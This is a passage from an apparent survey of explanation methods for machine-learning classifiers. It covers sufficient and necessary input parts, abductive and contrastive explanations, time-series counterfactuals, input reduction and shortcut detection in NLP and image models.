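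Part of the discrepancy comes from differences within the families. Sub-SpaCE and TSEvo are both evolutionary methods, but only Sub-SpaCE explicitly limits its edits to a few contiguous stretches. Paredes Cetina and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, and they capped TSEvo at 100 rounds of evolution, which may not have been enough. Testing two or three methods on the model in question is a better way to choose one than going by family. Schlegel and Seidl have published a software library, CFTS, that runs many of these methods with the same measures.

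Most methods ignore how channels depend on each other. When a machine speeds up, its vibration and temperature may rise together, so a counterfactual that changes only the vibration may describe a machine that could not exist. CoMTE replaces whole channels, which helps an engineer see which sensor to look at but doesn't ensure that the replaced channel fits the others. According to the survey, methods that change all channels jointly don't guarantee this fit either, and mostly rely on the model to penalize impossible combinations.

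Methods that change only a segment also work poorly when the label depends on the whole series. If a model detects a failing pump by a slow rise in pressure over an entire day, replacing ten minutes of the readings with those from a healthy pump will hardly affect the trend. Flipping the prediction requires replacing most of the day, which makes the counterfactual little more than a recording of the healthy pump.

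## Is a part that is enough also a part that is needed?

SIS and SEDC can explain the same prediction with entirely different words. In the review "not bad, great cast", SIS finds "great" first and SEDC finds "not". Both results are correct. The word "great" alone is enough to produce the prediction, but removing it from the review doesn't change the prediction. Removing "not" does, even though "not" alone isn't enough to produce it.

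Hiding one part of the input means showing the rest, so a part is necessary exactly when the rest is not sufficient. The table applies this to the four-word review with a threshold of 0, leaving out "cast", which doesn't affect the score.

| Part | Score of the part alone | Score of the rest | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.5 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| not, bad | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes | no |
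| not | -0.5 | -0.5 | no | yes |
| bad, great | -0.5 | -0.5 | no | yes |
| not, great | 1.5 | -2.5 | yes | yes |
| bad | -2.5 | 1.5 | no | no |

### Redundant evidence and joint evidence

"Great" and "not bad" are each enough for the positive label, so the label survives the loss of either one. The second toy model from the previous section shows this redundancy more clearly. It starts at -0.5 and adds 2 points if "superb", "great" or both are visible. In the review "superb, great", each word alone scores 1.5, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. An investigator who hid one word at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the label depends only on these two words.

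Joint evidence has the opposite pattern, in which each part is necessary but none is sufficient alone. Under the first toy model, the two-word review "not bad" scores 0.5, but "not" alone scores -0.5 and "bad" alone scores -2.5, so hiding either word flips the label.

These patterns also determine how long an explanation is. If a review contains ten words of praise and any one of them is enough, the smallest sufficient part has one word, but the smallest removal that flips the label has ten. If the model needs all ten, the numbers are reversed. So a short explanation from one search is not evidence that the other search would find a short one.

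A part that passes both the keep test and the removal test can be just a sufficient part combined with a necessary one. For example, "not" and "great" pass both tests as a pair, but "great" alone would pass the keep test and "not" alone would pass the removal test.

### How sufficient sets and flips fit together

The two kinds of explanation are exactly related if "sufficient" has its stronger meaning. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. This is a minimal robustly sufficient set. The paper defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can be changed, with the others held fixed, to alter the prediction.

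A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and that the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones.

In the four-word review, each word is either visible or hidden. "Not" and "bad" form a robustly sufficient set because the score stays positive whether "great" is hidden (0.5) or visible (2.5). "Not" and "great" also form one, since the score is 1.5 with "bad" hidden and 2.5 with it visible. "Bad" and "great" do not, because the label turns negative when "not" is hidden. No single word is enough. The minimal sets whose removal flips the label are "not" alone and "bad" and "great" together.

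| | flipping set: not | flipping set: bad, great |
|---|---|---|
| robustly sufficient set: not, bad | share "not" | share "bad" |
| robustly sufficient set: not, great | share "not" | share "great" |

A robustly sufficient set and a flipping set must have at least one word in common. If they had none, we could hide the whole flipping set while the robustly sufficient set stayed visible. The label would then have to flip because the flipping set was hidden and stay the same because the robustly sufficient set was visible, which is impossible.

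Conversely, any set that shares a word with every flipping set is robustly sufficient. If it were not, we could flip the label by hiding only words outside it. Those hidden words would contain a minimal flipping set that shares no word with the original set, which contradicts the assumption. The robustly sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every flipping set, and the minimal ones are the minimal hitting sets. By the same reasoning, the minimal flipping sets are the minimal hitting sets of the robustly sufficient sets.

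The relation fails for parts that merely pass the keep test. "Great" alone is sufficient, but it shares no word with the flipping set "not". The proof fails at its first step because the keep test hides everything except "great", whereas removing "not" leaves "bad" visible, and "bad" cancels "great". If showing more words could never turn a positive label negative, every sufficient part would be robustly sufficient, and the relation would hold for ordinary keep tests. The relation does hold for the "superb, great" review, where each word alone is sufficient and the only minimal flipping set contains both words.

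Testing each word by itself does not distinguish "bad" from "cast", since both fail the keep test and the removal test. But "bad" belongs to one of the minimal robustly sufficient sets and one of the minimal flipping sets, while "cast" belongs to none. By the theorem, a word in a minimal set of one kind is also in a minimal set of the other kind, so either complete list identifies the words that can make a difference.

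### Using one kind of explanation to find the other

The theorem can reveal an overlooked explanation, as it does in an example from Ignatiev and colleagues' own paper. A decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" for every long text and "read" for a short text that starts a new thread. It predicts "read" for a short follow-up only if the user knows the author. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, the paper gives "short" and "new thread" as the only abductive explanation.

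If that were so, changing the thread feature alone would flip the prediction. But a short follow-up by a known author still gets "read". To flip the prediction without changing the length, one has to change both the thread and the author. The contrastive explanations are therefore "length" alone and "thread" together with "author", and their minimal hitting sets include a second abductive explanation, "short" and "known author". This matches the tree, where every short text by a known author gets "read". The mistake does not affect the theorem.

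A program can use the same reasoning to list explanations. From the flipping sets found so far, it computes a minimal set that contains at least one member of each, then checks whether that set guarantees the prediction. If it does, the set is an abductive explanation. If not, the check produces an input that gets another label, from which the program can extract a new flipping set. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls the relation instrumental for listing both kinds of explanation and traces it to earlier work on model-based diagnosis, in which a program infers from a device's behavior which components are faulty.

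This requires a program that can check every combination of feature values, and therefore a logical description of the model. When a model is too complex to describe this way, *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) trains a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, to imitate it near the input. In the paper's example, a neural network predicts a politician's party from 16 votes in the US Congress. According to the formula for its three-tree imitation, voting "no" on freezing physicians' fees and on aid to El Salvador guarantees the prediction "Democrat", whatever the other 14 votes. But the imitation was only 91.66% accurate near that input, so the guarantee may not hold for the network itself.

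### What has to stay in place for a flip

A contrastive explanation establishes only that some change to the listed features alters the prediction while all other features stay the same. It doesn't show which of those other features have to stay the same. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) adds this information with a "conjunctive counterfactual", which has three parts: the features to change, an example with their new values (the witness), and the features that must keep their original values (the support). The new prediction holds whatever values the remaining features take.

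In the four-word review, the support distinguishes two kinds of flip that a removal test does not separate. Hiding "not" makes the label negative because "bad" then counts as negative evidence. The label stays negative if we also hide "great", but returns to positive if we hide "bad" instead, so the support is "bad". Hiding "bad" and "great" also makes the label negative, but because no evidence for a positive label remains. The support for this set is empty, since the label stays negative whether or not "not" is visible.

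The changed features are the same sets as the contrastive explanations, so a program can build on existing methods:

1. Find a contrastive explanation and an example that gets the new label.
2. Find an abductive explanation of that example's label that includes all the changed features. The paper proves that one always exists.
3. Report the unchanged features in that abductive explanation as the support.

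Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on 21 tabular datasets, with 3,755 predictions from groups of decision trees and 3,755 from small neural networks. The program found an explanation for every prediction, and the median explanation changed one feature. Listing all the closest inputs with a different label, which is nearer to the philosophers' idea of closest possible worlds, was much harder. For the tree models, 428 of the 3,755 attempts hit the five-minute limit, and one completed list had 17,697 entries.

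How much the guarantee covers depends on the model. On average, 58.3% of the features were free for the tree models but only 17.4% for the neural networks. In 21.8% of the networks' explanations, no feature was free, so the guarantee covered a single input. A better choice of example reduced this share to 11.8%. The networks had at most 1,121 parameters, and none of the models processed sequences, so these results are not evidence that the method would work on a modern text classifier.

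### From yes or no to probabilities

The guarantees above cover every possible value of a feature, while SIS uses one fixed replacement. Many methods fall between these two and draw replacement values at random. A part may then preserve the prediction with only some of the replacements, so the result is a probability.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined such probabilities for causes in general. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, adapt these ideas to parts of a time series:

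- PS = P(showing only the part keeps the prediction | hiding the part flips it)
- PN = P(hiding the part flips the prediction | showing only the part keeps it)
- PNS = P(showing only the part keeps the prediction and hiding it flips the prediction)

Suppose an investigator draws replacement values 100 times. The part passes both tests in 60 draws, only the keep test in 20, only the removal test in 10, and neither in 10. PNS is then 0.60, PN is 60/80 = 0.75, and PS is 60/70, or about 0.86.

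PS and PN can mislead when used alone. If a part passes the keep test in only one draw out of 100, and also passes the removal test in that draw, PN is 1 but PNS is 0.01. The high PN hides the fact that the part almost never keeps the prediction. With a single fixed replacement, PS may be undefined. In the four-word review, "great" passes the keep test, but hiding it does not flip the label, so the condition in the definition of PS is never met.

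Pearl's original version can have the same problem. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) examines whether a man's gender was sufficient for a lender's decision about him. The probability is undefined because calculating it requires cases in which a woman with bad credit received a loan, and the model contains none.

For text, the replacement words need to be chosen carefully, since a fluent guess may restore the word being tested. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) studies hate speech classifiers and fills gaps with words that are likely in context, but samples them only from texts labeled neutral, so an insult is less likely to be replaced with another insult. The method explains only predictions of hate speech, because it is hard to say why an ordinary remark is not hate speech.

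### Combining the two tests in one objective

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) measures how far a part is from meeting each of two conditions. The score for the part alone should be close to the score for the full input, and the score for the rest should be close to the score when everything is hidden. A weight *α* between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

*α* · |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x<sub>S</sub>*)| + (1 − *α*) · |*f*(*x*<sub>rest</sub>) − *f*(*x*<sub>∅</sub>)|

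Here *x*<sub>rest</sub> is the input with *S* hidden, and *x*<sub>∅</sub> is the input with everything hidden. When the replacements are random, each *f* is an average over them. The method looks for the set *S* with the lowest total among all sets up to a chosen size.

If we allow only one word from the four-word review, the best choice depends on *α*. "Great" alone scores 1.5, 1 point from the full review's 2.5, and hiding it leaves 0.5, 1 point from the empty input's -0.5. Its total is therefore 1 for any *α*. "Not" alone is 3 points from the full review's score, but hiding it leaves -0.5, the same as the empty input, so its total is 3*α*. The best choice is therefore "not" when *α* is below one third and "great" when it is above.

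The second condition differs slightly from the removal test. Hiding "not" meets it perfectly, but only because the evidence left in the text, "bad" and "great", happens to cancel out. Hiding "not" and "great" together flips the label more decisively, with a score of -2.5, but this is a 2-point failure under the formula because the score is below that of the empty input.

The paper also proves a numerical version of the overlap between sufficient and flipping sets. Suppose one set meets the first condition to within *ε*, another meets the second to within *ε*, and *ε* is less than half the gap between the full and empty scores. If either set still meets its condition no matter how many other features are added to it, the two sets must share a feature. "Great" and "not" can be disjoint because neither is this stable. Adding "bad" to "great", for example, moves the score from 1.5 to -0.5.

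Brain scans with several hemorrhages illustrate redundancy. The sufficient part contained one or two of the hemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary part included at least part of every hemorrhage. A doctor who saw only the sufficient part might think the model had missed the others. In one scan, hiding the necessary part lowered the model's score to about 0.64, its score for an average image. If the threshold were 0.5, even hiding this part would not change the label.

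The second experiment used a classifier that detects smiles. The sufficient part was the mouth, but hiding the mouth did not change the prediction. The paper attributes this to important features elsewhere, such as the eyes and dimples. However, a generative model had filled the hidden area, and it consistently drew another smile. The classifier may have relied on the mouth alone and responded to the new one. One could test this by filling the area with neutral mouths and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

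### Looking for needed stretches of a time series

Most explanation methods for time series look only for parts of the input that preserve the prediction. Ma and colleagues developed TimePNS to also remove from those parts anything the prediction doesn't need. Estimating PNS directly would take too much computation, so the method has two stages.

In the first stage, TimePNS trains a network to choose a small set of readings that preserves the classifier's output. It replaces the other readings with Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each time step and channel. It also trains a second network to describe the series with a few hidden factors and learn how each factor affects the others, at the same moment and later.

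The second stage changes one of these factors at one moment and works out how the change would spread to other factors and later time steps. It converts the result back into a series, runs the classifier on it, and records how much the probability of the original class falls:

Δ*p* = max(0, *p*(original series) − *p*(altered series)).

These drops train a gate to give more weight to factors that hurt the prediction when altered, and the gate then guides which readings are chosen. Changing hidden factors instead of raw readings is meant to keep the altered series realistic, but its success depends on how well the network has learned the factors. Because the drops measure lost confidence, a factor can receive a high weight even if altering it cannot change the label.

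The clearest test compared TimePNS with two earlier methods, TimeX and TimeX++, on three artificial datasets in which the important stretches are known. In the table, the combined measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method ranks important readings above unimportant ones. Recall is the share of important readings that a method finds, averaged over different cutoffs.

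| Measure and dataset | TimeX | TimeX++ | TimePNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| combined, SeqComb-MV | 0.688 | 0.666 | 0.746 |
| combined, LowVar | 0.867 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| combined, FreqShapes | 0.832 | 0.829 | 0.857 |
| recall, SeqComb-MV | 0.387 | 0.333 | 0.316 |
| recall, LowVar | 0.900 | 0.831 | 0.803 |
| recall, FreqShapes | 0.638 | 0.643 | 0.640 |

TimePNS has the best combined score on all three datasets, but its recall is lower than TimeX++'s on each. Lower recall is expected from a method designed to discard unnecessary readings, and TimePNS seems to discard some important ones too.

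Three real datasets record epilepsy, finger movements and spoken words, but nobody knows which of their readings are important. Ma and colleagues therefore kept or removed the readings that each method ranked highest, and TimePNS did best in both tests. They also took the top 25% of readings from TimePNS and from a rival, and compared the readings that only one of them had chosen. In five of six comparisons, replacing the readings unique to TimePNS changed the classifier's output more than replacing those unique to the rival.

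These real-data results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the evaluation hides readings with Gaussian noise, as TimePNS does during training. TimePNS therefore has an advantage, since it has learned which readings to keep among such noise. Ma and colleagues warn that altering raw readings can break the natural dependencies in a series, and they built the hidden factors for that reason, but their evaluation still alters raw readings. Repeating the evaluation with stretches copied from real series in place of the noise would show how much of the advantage remains.

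A part can be enough without being needed, as one series from the epilepsy data shows. TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS each selected half of the readings, and each selection was enough to preserve the prediction. Removing the half chosen by TimeX lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. The half that TimeX left out was therefore also enough by itself. This single example was chosen for illustration and doesn't show how often such splits occur.

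### The case against each test

The disagreement between the keep test and the removal test is partly about which is more vulnerable to quirks of the model. Carter and colleagues worry that looking for a small removal can produce adversarial artifacts, changes that exploit such quirks and tell us little about the model's normal behavior. The risk is serious for inputs with thousands of elements, such as images, because a search that tries many tiny removals and selects the most damaging one will tend to find quirks. But SIS also selects the best of many trials at each step, and the late steps of its search use nearly blank inputs, so the keep test has a similar weakness.

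A part found by removal depends on the rest of the input, as they also complain, but an explanation can state that dependence. For example, hiding "not" flips the label as long as "bad" stays visible, and we learn more about the model from that condition than from "not" alone.

Ma and colleagues object to the keep test because a stretch can pass it merely by being correlated with the important one. Their example is a heart trace with signs of a heart attack. In some channels the trace is raised at a certain point in each beat (ST elevation), and in opposite channels it is lowered (ST depression). They suppose that showing either sign alone preserves the prediction, but that hiding the elevation flips it while hiding the depression does not. The depression would then pass the keep test as an explanation, even though the model relies mainly on the elevation.

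However, a sign can't pass a keep test just by correlating with another sign in the data. If noise replaces everything except the depression, including the elevation, and the prediction survives, the model must be responding to the depression or to the noise. The depression may be a poor basis for a diagnosis, and a model that uses it may fail on patients who show only one of the signs, but the keep test has correctly found something the model can use.

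Ma and colleagues don't mention that the example also requires the rest of the trace to contain evidence against a heart attack, perhaps some normal-looking stretches. Otherwise, the depression would still preserve the prediction when only the elevation is hidden, as it does when shown alone. The depression is therefore like "great", which is enough alone but not next to "bad". A test for robust sufficiency would reject the depression for that reason, without checking whether it is necessary.

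If the rest of the trace were neutral, the two signs would be redundant. Hiding either one would leave the prediction unchanged, and only hiding both would flip the label. An investigator who hid them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

With a fixed replacement value, it takes only one more run of the model to test whether a sufficient part is also necessary, or whether a necessary part is also sufficient. If a sufficient part is not necessary, the rest of the input is sufficient too, and the investigator can search it for other evidence, as SIS does after setting aside the first subset it finds. If a necessary part is not sufficient, the investigator can then show it to the model with other elements until the prediction returns. For "not" in the four-word review, adding either "bad" or "great" is enough.

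## What does it mean when a meaningless fragment keeps the prediction?

Most of the sufficient parts described so far make sense to a reader. For example, "smell amazing wonderful" is a plausible reason to predict a high aroma rating. But a search for short sufficient parts can end with a word that gives a reader no plausible reason for the prediction. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave a model a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments", with a confidence of 0.78. When they cut the question to just "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

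### Removing the least important word

Feng and colleagues call their procedure input reduction. They define the importance of a word *x<sub>i</sub>* as the drop in the model's confidence in its original prediction *y* when that word is deleted:

*g*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | *x*) = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x*<sub>−*i*</sub>).

The procedure deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats until the prediction changes. The remnant is the last text that still had the original prediction. To save time, Feng and colleagues estimate importance from the gradient, which they report selects the same words as the exact calculation.

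Input reduction stops the first time the prediction flips, whereas BackSelect in SIS continues until nothing is visible. To find shorter remnants, Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which follows several partly reduced texts at once and may delete any of the five least important words.

Feng and colleagues tested a different model on each of three tasks. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. In SNLI, it labels the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. They shortened only the question or the hypothesis, so the model always saw the whole paragraph, picture or premise.

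The average remnant had 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA, while the Tesla question has seven. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. One SNLI premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted a contradiction and still predicted one when only "dancing" was left of the hypothesis, although its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706.

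Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group saw the full text and another saw the remnant. The last column of the table shows the workers' accuracy on remnants from a retrained model, described below. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers.

| Task | Full text | Remnant | Remnant after retraining |
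|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

The SNLI remnants were somewhat informative. People's accuracies on the three labels add up to 141%, compared with about 100% if they had ignored the text and guessed. Still, when workers had to choose between the remnant and the same number of randomly selected words from the same text, they preferred the remnant only about half the time.

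In one example, a passage names the places where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practiced, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first. Nobody could then tell which team the question was about, but the model gave the same answer and its confidence stayed near 0.9. Feng and colleagues point out that the fault is in the model, not the importance measure, which correctly showed that the model barely needed the team's name.

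The importance of a word can also change abruptly as other words are removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. A ranking of the words in the full text is therefore a poor guide to which will remain at the end.

### Training a model to be unsure

Feng and colleagues blame the remnants on overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability, but never teaches it to lower its confidence when the input fits no label. They therefore collected remnants of the training texts and fine-tuned each model to maximize

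Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*) + *λ* Σ *H*(*f*(*y* | *x̃*)).

The first sum covers ordinary examples *x* with their correct labels, and the second covers remnants *x̃*. *H* is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when the model gives every label the same probability. The weight *λ* sets how much the remnants count.

Accuracy on complete texts hardly changed, going from 77.4% to 78.0% on SQuAD and staying within 0.1 points on the other two tasks. The remnants grew to an average of 4.97 words on SQuAD, 2.20 on SNLI and 2.87 on VQA. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People did better on the new remnants than on the old ones, except on neutral SNLI pairs.

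Fine-tuning on texts shortened at random to the same lengths did not make the remnants longer. This suggests that the problem lies more in the particular words the search finds than in short texts generally. But the success of the retraining doesn't show why those words had kept the prediction. Training a model to have low confidence on "dancing" would suppress its answer whether that answer was an accident or reflected a pattern learned from the data.

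### Three explanations of a meaningless remnant

The model may rely on a real but shallow regularity in its training data. If most hypotheses that mention dancing were contradictions, predicting a contradiction from "dancing" would be a sensible guess on that dataset but a poor way to understand sentences.

The model's answer may also be an accident of training. A lone "did" is unlike the inputs the model was trained on, so a copy trained from another random seed might answer differently.

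Or the search may have exploited the model as an adversarial attack would. Input reduction tries many deletions and keeps those that preserve the prediction, so it could find rare combinations that happen to trigger a strong response. If so, most other fragments of the same length would not preserve the prediction.

These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Check | Shallow regularity | Accident | Exploit |
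|---|---|---|---|
| Do random fragments of the same length also keep the prediction? | sometimes | often, if the model is confident about any short text | rarely |
| Does the remnant work on a separately trained model? | usually | no more than chance | perhaps |
| Can a new model learn the true labels from remnants alone? | yes | no | only if the quirks are consistent |

More than one explanation can apply to the same fragment. "Dancing" alone is an odd input even if the word really is associated with contradictions, and a search may find a regularity as easily as a quirk.

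One result from Feng and colleagues suggests that the remnants reflect a regularity in SNLI. They showed 50 remnants for each of the three labels to a second model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. A shared default class cannot explain this, because a model that always gave one label would match only a third of the predictions. However, adversarial inputs sometimes fool several models trained on the same data, so this agreement doesn't rule out an exploit.

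### Learning from the retained pixels

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* tests this most directly, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers ran BackSelect on each photograph, kept the last 5% of pixels remaining (about 51 of 1,024), and set the rest to zero. They then trained new networks on the retained pixels of the training images, with the true labels, and tested them on the retained pixels of the test images. As a control, they repeated this with randomly chosen pixels.

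| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole images | whole images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| whole images | selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| whole images | random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| selected 5% | selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| random 5% | random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Four people who tried to classify a sample of the selected pixels were right only 19.2% of the time. The paper calls this kind of failure "overinterpretation", in which a model finds strong evidence for a class in a pattern that means nothing to people.

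The new networks' success is evidence that the retained pixels reflect a regularity in the data. These networks had never seen a whole image, so the sparse images were not off-distribution for them, and no one had searched for their weaknesses. If the original networks' answers had been accidents, the retained pixels would have had no consistent connection with the true classes, and the new networks could have memorized the training images but would have failed on the test images.

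The way the pixels were selected complicates this argument. BackSelect kept the pixels that best supported the original network's prediction from the whole image, so the pattern of retained pixels may reveal that prediction. The researchers used the predicted class instead of the true one to avoid revealing the correct answer, but the two are the same for more than nine images in ten.

The paper's supplement suggests that such a leak matters. A ResNet20 reached 94.9% accuracy when trained on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 selected from each image, but only 92.5% when trained on whole images. Hiding pixels cannot add information about an image's content, so the improvement must come from the ResNet18's selection. One could measure the leak by assigning each image a random class, selecting pixels that support that class, and training a new network to predict the class from those pixels. If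 the network succeeded on test images, the selection alone would be enough to transmit a label.

Random pixels do not have this problem, and networks trained on them still got about half the test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers kept 10% of the pixels. An Inception v3 network was right 71.4% of the time when trained on selected pixels, 64.5% when trained on random pixels, and 77.2% when trained on whole images. When the correct class only had to be among the network's top five guesses, random pixels did slightly better than selected ones, at 85.4% against 83.7%. So sparse pixels contain a good deal of real information about the class.

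It is unclear whether the original networks use this information. They did no better than guessing on random pixels from CIFAR-10. Other networks trained on whole images also did poorly on the selected pixels. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of the pixel subsets selected using it correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different starting point, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. The paper interprets this as evidence that networks can rely on many different patterns in the same data. The same result would be expected if each search had exploited the quirks of its own network.

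Overconfidence does not seem to be the whole explanation. After the researchers calibrated ResNet20, adjusting its confidence to match its accuracy, its average sufficient set grew only from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image. Both averages use a confidence threshold of 0.99, which fewer images reached after calibration.

The location of the retained pixels is weaker evidence of what a model relies on than it appears, because it depends partly on the search method. Inception v3's sufficient pixels clustered along the borders of ImageNet photographs, and in a picture of a pizza they showed mostly the plate and the table. The paper concludes that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the faster search used for ImageNet also favored the edges on CIFAR-10, unlike the original search. The original search did leave many pixels on the bottom border with ResNet20, but these moved toward the center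 when the program broke ties at random.

Applying these results to text is risky because words differ from pixels. A few scattered pixels can preserve the rough layout of a picture, since neighboring pixels often have nearly the same color, but deleting a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, tried a similar experiment with programming tasks. SIS reduced the search query "Read a text file line by line" to "red" and "lin", and models trained on such fragments did almost as well as those trained on complete inputs. They also masked up to 80% of the data and report that performance changed by less than 10%, but in their results the share of searches with a correct program among the top five fell from 0.82 to 0.69. It is unclear whether they masked the test inputs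 or only the training data. If they masked only the training data, the experiment would not show how the models handle fragments.

### Labeling sentence pairs from one sentence

A cleaner test for text is the partial-input baseline, in which researchers choose one part of the input in advance and train a classifier on only that part of every example. Because the part is fixed, no search can leak the answer. For SNLI, they usually train the classifier on the hypothesis without the premise. The task then makes no sense, since nobody can judge whether "he is eating food" follows from a sentence they have not seen.

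*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports that a RoBERTa model trained on hypotheses alone was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for one trained on both sentences. Guessing would give about 33%. The hypothesis-only model did better than guessing because crowd workers, who saw a photo caption and wrote a hypothesis for each label, left clues to the label in their wording. For example, they often used a negation to contradict a caption.

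This confirms that SNLI contains a shallow regularity, but a model trained on both sentences doesn't necessarily use it. Srikanth and Rudinger compare the model to a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat when the relevant context is hidden, but may learn to do the task properly when it is available.

To test whether the full model used the premise, they selected pairs that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly. They then changed the correct label by rewriting only the premise. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl was walking the ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she was sitting on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis followed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the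 same label both times.

Across 300 rewritten SNLI pairs, the full model gave the new correct label about 73% of the time. The word-counting model did so 16% of the time, although it also received both sentences, so the full model usually used the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger write that the full model's accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% for pairs that changed from neutral to entailment. They attribute some of the errors in their experiments to strong clues in the unedited sentence that overrode the new context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and found that some models trained on complete inputs rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

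In input reduction too, a fragment that can produce a prediction is not necessarily the reason for the prediction on the full input. Suppose the toy sentiment model had an extra rule that added 1 point for "cast" when no other word was visible. "Cast" alone would then score 0.5 and keep the positive label of "not bad, great cast". But the rule doesn't apply to the full review, so it played no part in the original prediction. Even a pattern that the model learned may affect its predictions only when the rest of the input is missing.

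### Turning remnants into a list of shortcuts

A single remnant is weak evidence about complete texts, but one can check whether the same words go with the same prediction there. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, do this automatically:

1. Mask the words of a text from least to most important until the label flips, and record the last remnant and its label as a pattern, such as "worst" → negative.
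2. In a second dataset from a different source, find the texts that contain the pattern's words and count how often the model gives them the pattern's label.
3. In the original dataset, check how often that label is correct when the model gives it to texts with those words.
4. Compare the model's F1 score on the texts from step 2 with its score on the whole second dataset.

A pattern counts as a shortcut if it works well in the original dataset, the model often follows it in the second, and the model does worse than usual on the second dataset's texts that contain it. Haraguchi and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa models for sentence pairs and for sentiment. The second datasets were ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult sentence pairs, and Amazon reviews.

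| Pattern | Model follows it, second dataset | Correct, original dataset | Change in F1, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" in the hypothesis → contradiction | 80.3% | 99.3% | -9.0 |
| "not" in the hypothesis → contradiction | 55.0% | 94.5% | -55.6 |
| "soon" in the hypothesis → neutral | 64.1% | 100.0% | -6.5 |
| "worst" → negative | 97.5% | 81.7% | -25.4 |
| "Excellent" → positive | 96.2% | 100.0% | -7.2 |

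The patterns with negations match the known habits of the crowd workers, while the one with "soon" was a new finding. Words such as "worst" are legitimate evidence of sentiment, but Haraguchi and colleagues found that neutral Amazon reviews often combine praise and complaints, and the model seemed to use only one of the two.

The counts are stronger evidence of a regularity than a remnant alone, because they come from complete texts. But they don't prove that the listed word caused the prediction. A review with "worst" in it usually contains other complaints too, and Haraguchi and colleagues did not remove the word to see whether the label changed. Some of the lower scores may also reflect how the ANLI examples were chosen, since people wrote them to make models fail.

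The method can also mislead when the model has a default class. If masking never flips the label, the method records the last remaining word as a pattern, even though the model might have given an empty text the same label. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns may not be genuine. Their method identifies only specific words, so it cannot detect a more abstract shortcut, such as predicting entailment whenever the two sentences share many words.

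### Fragments and newer language models

Researchers have often used the same kind of test to question whether models reason. Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, applied input reduction to a small neural network that turned school arithmetic problems into equations. On average, they could remove 62.3% of the words before the network gave a wrong equation. It still gave the right equation for a problem about Emily's cards when only three number symbols and the words "Bruce" and "apples" remained. Newcomb and Kalita conclude that the network does little real reasoning, but they warn that its confidence was very high on almost every input, including those it got wrong. This makes confidence a poor guide to which word to remove next.

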